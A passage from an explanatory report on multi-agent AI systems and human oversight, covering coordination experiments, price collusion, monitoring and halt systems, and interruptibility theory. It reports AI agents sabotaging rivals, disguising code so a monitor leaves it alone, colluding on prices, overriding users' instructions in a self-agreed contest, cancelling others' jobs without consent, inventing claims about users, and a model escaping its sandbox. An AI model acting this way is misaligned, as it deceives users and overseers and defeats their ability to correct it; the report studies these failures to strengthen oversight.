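| Team told the order, with a lead that drops the last change | 95% | 96% |

The last three rows come from four or five episodes per model, so the differences among them may be due to chance. All three results are still much higher than those for an unguided lead. The single agent never received the order of priority either, so these rows show the value of stating priorities more than any advantage of a team.

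Across all three scenarios, teams achieved about 80% of the best value and the single agent about 92%. The teams had particular trouble putting important changes first. In pairs of changes that a team merged, the more valuable one came first only 19% to 49% of the time, depending on the model and scenario, while random order would give 50%. The single agent got the order right at least 97% of the time. The queue took changes in the order they arrived, so perhaps the teams' less valuable changes were often ready sooner.

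### Urgent patients in a full clinic

At the clinic, an agent must move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. An attempt succeeds if the urgent patient has an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient has a new one. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams have between 17 and 52 agents.

In half of the scenarios, the patient explains everything in one call, while in the rest the facts are spread over two to five calls. For example, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. His clinic advises a blood test on the day a patient starts any drug that interacts with warfarin, as this antibiotic does, so he needs a test today. Neither agent can work this out from its own call alone.

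The success rates were:

| Model | Facts in one call: single agent | Facts in one call: team | Facts in several calls: single agent | Facts in several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

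For the GPT models, most of the loss came from splitting up the facts. Opus 5 teams did about as badly when every patient explained everything at once, so their loss had a different cause.

The records show that in the scenarios with several calls, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed. For 57%, the agent that last dealt with the patient already knew them all. Opus 5 agents usually booked these urgent patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, even though the clinic's rules allowed the move. The same reluctance to disturb other people's arrangements may have protected other users' computing jobs, which no Opus 5 agent stopped without asking or telling the owner.

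Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5. In only 47% of the cases where its teams failed a patient in these scenarios, one agent had all the facts about the patient at some point. Sonnet 5 agents also tended to offer a place on the waiting list, advice on self-care or the emergency department instead of an appointment.

Messages didn't help much here. Teams that couldn't send them did at least as well with every model except GPT-5.6-terra, and Opus 5 teams did clearly better without them (81.0% against 69.5%). Agents without messages could still read the shared patient notes and the calendar. Sending a message ended an agent's turn, so an agent that wrote to a colleague before booking had to delay the booking.

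Firm rules worked very well. The strongest set had three parts:

1. Don't send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day appointment.
2. If you hear something important about another patient, open that patient's record and act on it yourself.
3. Book the appointment before ending the call.

With these rules, success over all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Single agents without the rules scored 84.3% (Opus 5) and 74.2% (Sonnet 5). For Opus 5, the rule about same-day appointments seems to have been enough, because two other sets of rules that included it did about as well. Sonnet 5 teams reached 91.8% with a set that included the rule about acting on what you hear, and 82.9% when a different rule replaced it.

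These rules are tailored to the clinic's problems. They show that the agents could do the work, but a team facing an unfamiliar task would first need someone to work out the right rules.

### One request in a group order

The food orders and trips test whether a group keeps to one person's explicit request. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the team not to buy him the expensive certified gluten-free dishes, because two gluten-free sides are enough. If the agents respect this, everyone's dinner fits within the budget, at a total of $91.90. A well-meaning agent could easily order him a full meal and leave too little money for the others.

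A single agent honoured such requests in 88% of episodes with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, while teams honoured them in 44% and 37%. Single agents also did better in the nine scenarios where the request concerned somebody's safety, such as eating early because of medication.

When teams failed, someone had usually mentioned the request. In at least 94% of the episodes that ended in an order or booking, a message with the request had gone to the agent that placed it. But the software delivered messages only at the start of an agent's next turn, and the agent could place the order or booking before then. Depending on the model, the request was in the agent's context when it did so in only 47% to 67% of these episodes. Teams kept to the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had seen it, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

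Paliskara and colleagues took Claude teams' failed episodes and ran them again with different remedies. The share that now kept to the request was:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can place the order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same check, plus notes on each person's items and approval by that person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

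Many failures disappeared when the task was rerun unchanged, so chance plays a large part in these episodes. Having a lead made no real difference compared with a plain rerun, because a lead can also place an order too early. The message check directly prevents this mistake.

Ordinary instructions worked less well than the check. Agents were given house rules not to check out early and to ask the owner's agent before changing another person's items. Success in new episodes rose to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the single agent's rate. Despite the rules, more than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent.

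Agents also made things up about the people involved. A language model used to check the records flagged at least one unsupported claim, such as an invented preference, in 58% of episodes with Opus 5 teams and 53% with Sonnet 5 teams. House rules didn't noticeably reduce this. The study doesn't establish whether such claims caused groups to ignore requests.

### Could one agent serve everyone?

The single agent in *Worse Together* received every user's request, and for the dinner it could also read everyone's private notes. People who work for different companies or don't know each other might refuse to give one agent that access. The scores don't measure how well agents protected private information.

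Serving several people is hard for one agent too. *Muses-Bench* tests single agents whose users have conflicting goals, private information and different levels of authority. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 85.6%, and no model scored above 64.8% at arranging meetings. Grok 3 Mini protected privacy 99.6% of the time but scored 60.1% for usefulness. These models are older than the ones in *Worse Together*, so newer models may do better.

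The clinic comparison also slightly favours the single agent, because the experimenters selected scenarios that one Sonnet 5 agent could handle well. This helped them separate coordination from basic ability, but randomly chosen scenarios might have produced a smaller gap.

It is also unclear whether the remedies work on other models, since Paliskara and colleagues tested them only on Claude models. They acknowledge that a workspace shared by strangers may not have a lead or extra guidance. A message check is easier to arrange, because the company that runs the ordering service can require it for everyone.

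The group has released the budget, clinic and personal-assistant scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running an Opus 5 team once through its 74 scenarios uses about 3.4 billion tokens, so a full replication will be too expensive for most other researchers.

### Three languages for one program

The users in *Worse Together* could all accept some compromise. Anthropic tested a harder case, in which no result could satisfy everyone. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

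All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and disguise what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, when one agent locked the others out
- withdrawal, when all but one agent gave up
- truce, when all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way
- no settlement within the four hours

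Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those episodes one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

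Anthropic's test can't show how often such conflicts happen in real use. The experimenters created the contradiction deliberately, gave the agents enough access to lock each other out, and tested only Claude models. Anthropic does report that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test.

In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, apologised, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. This is probably the best they could do, because only the users could decide which language the program should use.

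In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled it themselves with the speed contest mentioned earlier, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. The agent that had been assigned the language Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be picking measurements that favored its own side.

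The contest ended the sabotage, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, because of a rule that only the agents had agreed to. Speed is a sensible way to compare programs, but none of the users had asked for the fastest version. A user might have good reasons to prefer a slower language, such as having staff who can maintain it.

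## How coordination among agents can weaken human intervention

The users whose agents gave way in the speed contest could still have overruled the result, but only if they noticed in time and could undo it. Human intervention means a person inspecting, correcting, pausing or stopping agents while they work. Coordination can weaken it in five ways. Agents can act faster than people can review, spread responsibility so widely that nobody knows which agent to correct, or settle questions their users should decide. They can also coordinate without sending messages that a person could read, and a team built to survive the loss of a member can keep working after a person removes one.

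Experiments have measured parts of how coordination among agents can weaken human intervention, but much of the case is still argument. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the broadest account in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They distinguish three failures: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market. They argue that making each agent safe on its own isn't enough, because a group can develop abilities or goals that no single member has. If so, a person who inspects the agents one by one may find nothing to correct.

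In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) work through two imagined cases, an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, trading agents could make prices volatile by following one another, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Because both cases are imagined, they can't show how likely such risks are.

### More actions than a person can check

In an invented example, 16 agents each take 4 actions a minute, and one person can check 2 actions a minute. The team takes 64 actions a minute, so the person checks 1 in 32, or about 3%. The number of unchecked actions grows by 62 a minute. After an hour it reaches 3,720, and the person would need 31 hours to check them all.

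If one agent starts doing damage and the person picks actions to check at random, they check one of that agent's actions only once every 8 minutes on average, and the agent takes 32 actions in that time.

Harm that depends on a combination of actions is even harder to catch. One agent might move customer records into a folder, and another might later publish that folder, which had been safe to publish an hour earlier. Each action looks routine on its own. If the person checks actions randomly and independently, they will check both only about once in a thousand times.

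OpenAI reports a related problem with single models that work for hours or days. One model got around its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. It took an hour to find a vulnerability, while earlier models had given up. OpenAI concludes that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track what a model is trying to do over a long run. Tracking this should be even harder with a team, because a reviewer first has to piece the actions together from several agents' records, but OpenAI's example doesn't test that.

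Other models can do most of the checking. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. People then review alerts instead of actions. In the illustration, if a monitor flagged 1 action in 32, the person would have just enough time to check every alert but would see only the actions the monitor flagged.

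Competition may also push companies to review less. Hammond and colleagues predict that systems that act on their own will have an advantage over systems that wait for people. Anthropic warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. It also warns that interactions among agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

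### Finding the agent to correct

A person who notices that something has gone wrong still has to find out where. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and for checks on incomplete files. The tester agent instead added tests for an unrelated function, and the next review accepted them. The fault could lie with the tester, with the review that accepted the tests, or with instructions that never made anyone responsible for acting on a review, and correcting the wrong one would leave the problem in place.

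Liu and colleagues measured how well models identify the type of failure in 851 records, using the fourteen MAST categories. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most failures of each type and few of its labels are wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 and a smaller GPT model 0.173. Adding information about how the agents were connected and which failures are common in such teams raised the scores to 0.399 and 0.350. This nearly closed the gap between the models, but neither was reliable. Even a correct label gives only the type of failure, so a person still has to work out which agent to correct.

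A more direct approach is to ask what would have happened without a particular agent. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, removed agents from teams running on GPT-5.4, reran the tasks and compared the results with a model's predictions. On the Minecraft crafting test, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these errors, the model predicted that the smaller team would succeed, but the team failed. GPT-5.4, the stronger model, overestimated the smaller teams more than GPT-5-mini did.

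Removing agents one at a time and rerunning the task worked better. This identified the most important agents about as well as methods that test many combinations, and reduced the computation by a factor of 2.2 to 11.9. But people can do this only with tasks they can repeat, which rules out a live incident in which the agents have already sent payments.

Which agent looks most important also depends on what a person plans to change. In teams with a lead, removing agents made the lead look by far the most important, while giving one agent at a time a different model spread the effects much more evenly. In a medical team, some agents that improved the diagnoses made the team's ethical conduct worse. Lu and colleagues raised the team's ethics score without losing accuracy by changing the roles that did harm. Attribution can therefore guide a correction if the person first decides which result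 to protect.

Agents can also mislead people about which agent caused harm. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. Other agents disguised harmful code as a rival's. A person who trusted these labels could easily have stopped the wrong agent.

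### Decisions that belong to the users

Agents sometimes make decisions that their users should make, as they did in the speed contest. Agents in *Worse Together* also cancelled computing jobs without the owners' consent. The experiments measured this behaviour, but the claim that it weakens human intervention is an inference.

The inference is reasonable because a decision gets harder to reverse once others have acted on it. A user who still wanted the Go version after the contest would have to tell an agent to break an agreement that two other agents had relied on. If an agent cancelled a user's overnight job at midnight, the user may not find out until morning, when the budget has been spent.

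Hammond and colleagues list mistaken and rigid commitments among the risks of multi-agent systems. They suggest research on keeping people involved and on limiting what agents can commit to. One simple limit would be to let agents agree on how to do the work but let users decide what each of them gets. For example, agents could agree to take turns on a server, but they would have to ask the users before dropping anyone's request.

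### Matching prices without a message

Anthropic's pricing game is the clearest evidence that agents can coordinate without leaving an agreement for anyone to find. The sellers matched prices even when they could only read the public listings. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices, after one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

Sellers wouldn't need to talk to each other to keep prices high. Suppose five sellers buy at 10 and charge 15, and 100 customers split evenly among the cheapest sellers. Each seller then earns 100 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets every customer and earns 499, which is 399 more. But if the others respond by cutting their price to 10, nobody earns anything. The seller then misses out on the 100 it would have earned each round, so four such rounds cancel its gain. A seller that expects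 this response has good reason to keep its price at 15, and it can check the public list to see whether the others are doing the same.

If agents collude over a private channel, a person can read the messages and close the channel. Here the sellers coordinated through their prices, which can't be hidden because customers need to see them too. A regulator would have to judge the sellers' conduct by comparing it with what independent sellers would have done.

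Anthropic reports that the agents' prices matched in the version without messages, but this alone doesn't prove that they colluded. Sellers with equal costs also end up charging equal prices when they compete hard, and copies of one model tend to make the same choices anyway. To tell collusion from competition, we need to know how far prices stayed above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how large the profit margins were in that version. Its conclusion that the agents colluded is still plausible, since they did so openly when they could talk.

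One possible test is to make one seller cut its price for a few rounds. If the others briefly go below the new price and then all return to the old one, they are probably enforcing a shared price. A person could also delay the public list, so that sellers can't respond immediately, and see whether prices fall. Hammond and colleagues treat detecting collusion among AI systems as an open research problem.

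### Interrupting one agent while it learns

Agents that learn can adapt to a person's interventions as well as to each other. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors to protect it, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay inside, which the person did not intend.

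An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats this as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their creators correct what the creators see as mistakes.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour:

π_int(a | h) = θ I(h) π_stop(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

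Here π is the agent's normal policy, h is everything that has happened so far, and I(h) is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 if not. The policy π_stop is what the agent does when interrupted, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff, and θ is the probability that the agent follows π_stop when the button is pressed.

Whether interruptions distort learning depends on how the agent values an action. Two common methods add the reward r to an estimate of what comes next, reduced by a factor γ:

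Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose a robot's best next action is worth 10, but a person interrupts it and makes it take one worth 0. Q-learning still counts the 10, while Sarsa counts the 0, so a robot trained with Sarsa learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action that the robot's normal policy would have picked.

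One of the conditions is that the agent keeps exploring, so it can't obey the button every time while it is learning. In one schedule from the proof, the agent obeys with probability θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores the button about 7% of the time after a million steps. With c = 0.01, this falls to 0.07%, but exploration under constant interruption becomes much slower. These schedules allow for a person pressing the button at every step, so agents that people interrupt only occasionally could obey far more reliably.

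### Why interrupting one agent changes the others

Agents that are each safe to interrupt on their own may not be safe to interrupt as a team. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars are rewarded for speed and penalized for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. On a snowy day, Adam may then be too afraid of a collision to brake, even though his brakes still work.

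Bob's car learned from interruptions to the other car, even though nobody interrupted it directly. Making each car safely interruptible individually therefore doesn't solve the problem.

The definition for one agent also breaks down, because it compares the agent's behaviour with the best possible policy. In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at each step of learning. They require that the agents keep trying every action in every state, and that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns from a given experience:

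P(new Qᵢ | all Q, s, a, θ) = P(new Qᵢ | all Q, s, a)

Qᵢ is agent i's table of estimated values, s is the state, and a is the action the table records. The equation means that once these are known, θ makes no difference to how the table changes.

Joint-action learners, which keep a separate value for every combination of actions, meet this requirement under three conditions:

- Each agent can see what all the others did.
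- The learning rule is neutral, which means that it doesn't use θ, either directly or through its data. Q-learning qualifies and ordinary Sarsa doesn't.
- The agents explore enough to try everything despite the interruptions.

These conditions are not enough for independent learners, which record only their own actions. In the temperature task from the start of the report, if the sender and receiver have settled on Celsius and a person then forces the receiver to use Fahrenheit in 60% of rounds, the sender's average reward for Celsius falls from 1 to 0.4, while Fahrenheit would earn 0.6. The sender sees only its own choice and the reward, so it learns to switch to Fahrenheit even though nobody interrupted it. A joint-action learner would record that two Celsius choices earn 1 and a mismatch earns 0, which stays true however often the person intervenes.

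El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the general result with a similar game and propose a remedy. After each step, every independent learner receives a signal showing whether any agent was interrupted, and it learns nothing from steps where one was. Bob's car would then not learn from the moments when Adam braked. In the remaining steps, following closely brings only the penalty, so the car has no reason to do it.

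Discarding data can also cause problems. If a person always intervenes just after a robot reaches a cliff, and the robot discards the interrupted steps, it may never learn that its path leads to the cliff. The proof avoids this by assuming that the interruption affects only which actions the agents take, and that the outcome doesn't affect which steps they discard.

Human interventions can still distort how joint-action learners choose their actions. Those that Claus and Boutilier tested in the climbing game weighted each value by how often the partner had picked the corresponding action, and a person's interventions would change those counts. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the requirement would then have to cover everything the agent's choice depends on, including its predictions about its partner.

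These results are theorems about agents that store values in small tables and observe the full state. El Mhamdi and colleagues ran no experiments and left neural networks to future work. Most language-model agents don't update their weights during a task, so the theorems don't apply to them directly, but many do keep notes. An agent that writes down "the user stopped us when we touched the billing code" may later avoid that code or leave it out of its reports, and teammates that read the note may do the same. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for agents that learn from notes.

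### When a teammate takes over

Safe interruptibility deals with temporary interruptions, but a person may also want to remove an agent permanently. Features designed to help a team survive a crash can interfere with this. Locks expire, groups elect a new leader when the old one stops responding, and free agents pick up unfinished tasks. Software that detects only that an agent has stopped responding can't distinguish a crash from a shutdown by a person.

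For example, an agent might be deleting old customer accounts when a person realises that the list is wrong and shuts the agent down. A few minutes later, the agent's claim on the task expires, and a teammate picks up the task and continues deleting from the same list. To prevent this, the stop order would also have to withdraw the task and record that a person stopped it and why.

This danger is inferred from how such systems work, and experiments haven't measured it directly. The nearest measurements come from Lu and colleagues, who calculated how evenly the effects of removing an agent were spread across a team. On their scale, 1 means every agent matters equally and 0 means only one agent matters. On the crafting test, teams with a lead scored 0.58 to 0.60 and teams without one scored 0.71 to 0.72. Removing the right agent therefore disrupts a team with a lead more than a team of peers,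 though the gap is moderate. Lu and colleagues measured lost success on ordinary tasks, so their results don't show whether a team would continue something harmful.

Removing an agent can also do damage if other systems depend on it. Darius and colleagues include "agent exit risks" among the dangers that earlier studies had not considered.

### What a halt leaves running

OpenAI has built a system that can stop many agents quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers this service among other safeguards.

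A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it doesn't.

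The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

In 35 seconds, the 16 agents in the earlier illustration would take about 37 actions. They could take far more before anyone noticed a problem, because a person making random checks would look at a given agent only once every 8 minutes. Detecting problems faster would therefore help more than stopping the agents faster.

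Stopping a model's output doesn't stop the programs that its agents have already started. The background programs that flooded Anthropic's job queue each sent 30 requests a second without calling a model for every request, so they would keep going after a halt. In the language experiment, agents left scripts running that repeatedly found and shut down their rivals' programs. If a person restarted a rival's program, the scripts could shut it down again even with every agent halted.

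A halt can also leave work half finished. An agent may have changed the server's data format but not the app's, or stopped while holding a lock that everyone else needs. Releasing the lock at once would let other agents build on a broken version. A more careful procedure has four steps:

1. Refuse the team any more model output.
2. Stop the programs that its agents started, and cancel their passwords and access keys.
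3. Freeze the task list, so that no other agent takes over the work.
4. Save a copy of the current state, then complete or undo the unfinished changes before releasing any locks.

Standing still can be unsafe when an agent is interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong's π_stop, the policy an agent follows during an interruption, can be any behaviour, such as moving away from a cliff. A team of agents halfway through moving a database might instead finish copying the current table or restore the old one. Designers have to prepare this behaviour in advance, because a halted agent can't work it out.

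### Halts, checkpoints and owners

People can keep control of a team in at least three ways, and each deals with a different problem:

| Measure | Where it helps | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the whole team | Nobody knows which agent is at fault, or teammates would take over its work | Stops useful work too, and may leave changes half finished |
| Making agents wait for a person at set points | The next step is irreversible or belongs to a user | Slows the team, and people may approve without reading |
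| Naming a human owner for each agent or decision | Nobody knows whom to ask or who may give the order | Doesn't give the owner any more time to review |

A halt is easier to justify if restarting is easy. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Such a pause is easier for a research company than for an electricity grid operator that relies on agents to balance supply. The grid operator needs a fallback that runs without the agents before anyone can safely halt them.

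Waiting for a person is a synchronisation point whose condition is approval. The number of such points matters a great deal. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of r a minute, and a person handles 2 a minute with randomly varying review times, a standard formula gives the average time for a request, including the wait, as

1 / (2 − r) minutes.

An answer takes one minute on average when the agents send one request a minute, and ten minutes when they send 1.9. The team of 16 agents reaches the first rate by asking about 1 action in 64, and the second by asking about roughly 1 in 34. The formula assumes that agents get on with other work while they wait. If they don't, the queue stays shorter, but much of the team is idle.

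Checkpoints should therefore cover only a few important actions, such as payments, deletions and publication. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a version of this for agents that run all the time. Users set rules for what the agents may do on their own, and a separate check runs before the agents act.

Software also has to enforce the wait for permission. In *Worse Together*, a check that blocked group orders while messages were unread worked better than an instruction not to order too early. An agent could skip a checkpoint that exists only in its prompt if it believes that it already has permission or that a teammate got it.

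The case for named owners rests on argument rather than measurement. Hammond and colleagues warn that nobody may be accountable when many interacting systems cause harm, and they call for work on who bears moral and legal responsibility for harm that no single system caused. Giving each agent an owner isn't enough, because many failures arise in the interactions between agents. For example, the data format that connects an app and its server needs its own owner. The team as a whole also needs an owner, since someone must have the authority to halt it without first finding every user.

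### When a team is easier to control

Current teams of AI agents often coordinate too poorly to do much together. Two coding agents frequently fail to combine two compatible features, and none of Anthropic's teams of up to 80 agents built a game that people could enjoy. A harmful plan that needed as much coordination would probably fail too.

This is only partly reassuring. The pricing agents needed only a public list and the same incentive, not a shared plan. Poor coordination also causes harm by itself, as in the case of the flooded job queue. Developers are working hard to make teams of agents coordinate better, so any safety that comes from their failures to coordinate is likely to be temporary.

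When a team has a lead agent, a person can correct the lead's plan instead of writing to every worker, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that removing the lead usually disrupts the team most. But workers that already have their instructions may keep following them for a while, and a mistaken correction reaches every worker. The person also depends on the lead's summary of the work, which may leave out important details.

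Agents that communicate in words leave records that people can read. Anthropic could quote the price agreement because the agents wrote it down, and researchers traced many failures in shared code to particular promises and unanswered questions. A single agent that made the same decisions internally might leave less to inspect. But the records are so long that they are more useful for finding out what happened than for stopping it in time. The traces experts read for MAST averaged more than 15,000 lines, and reading one at two lines a second would take about two hours.

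In many of the truces in Anthropic's language experiment, the agents also explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program. From such a report, a person can learn where the problem is and make the decision that only users can make. But the agents asked only after they had sabotaged one another. A request would be much more useful when an agent first discovers that a teammate has different orders.
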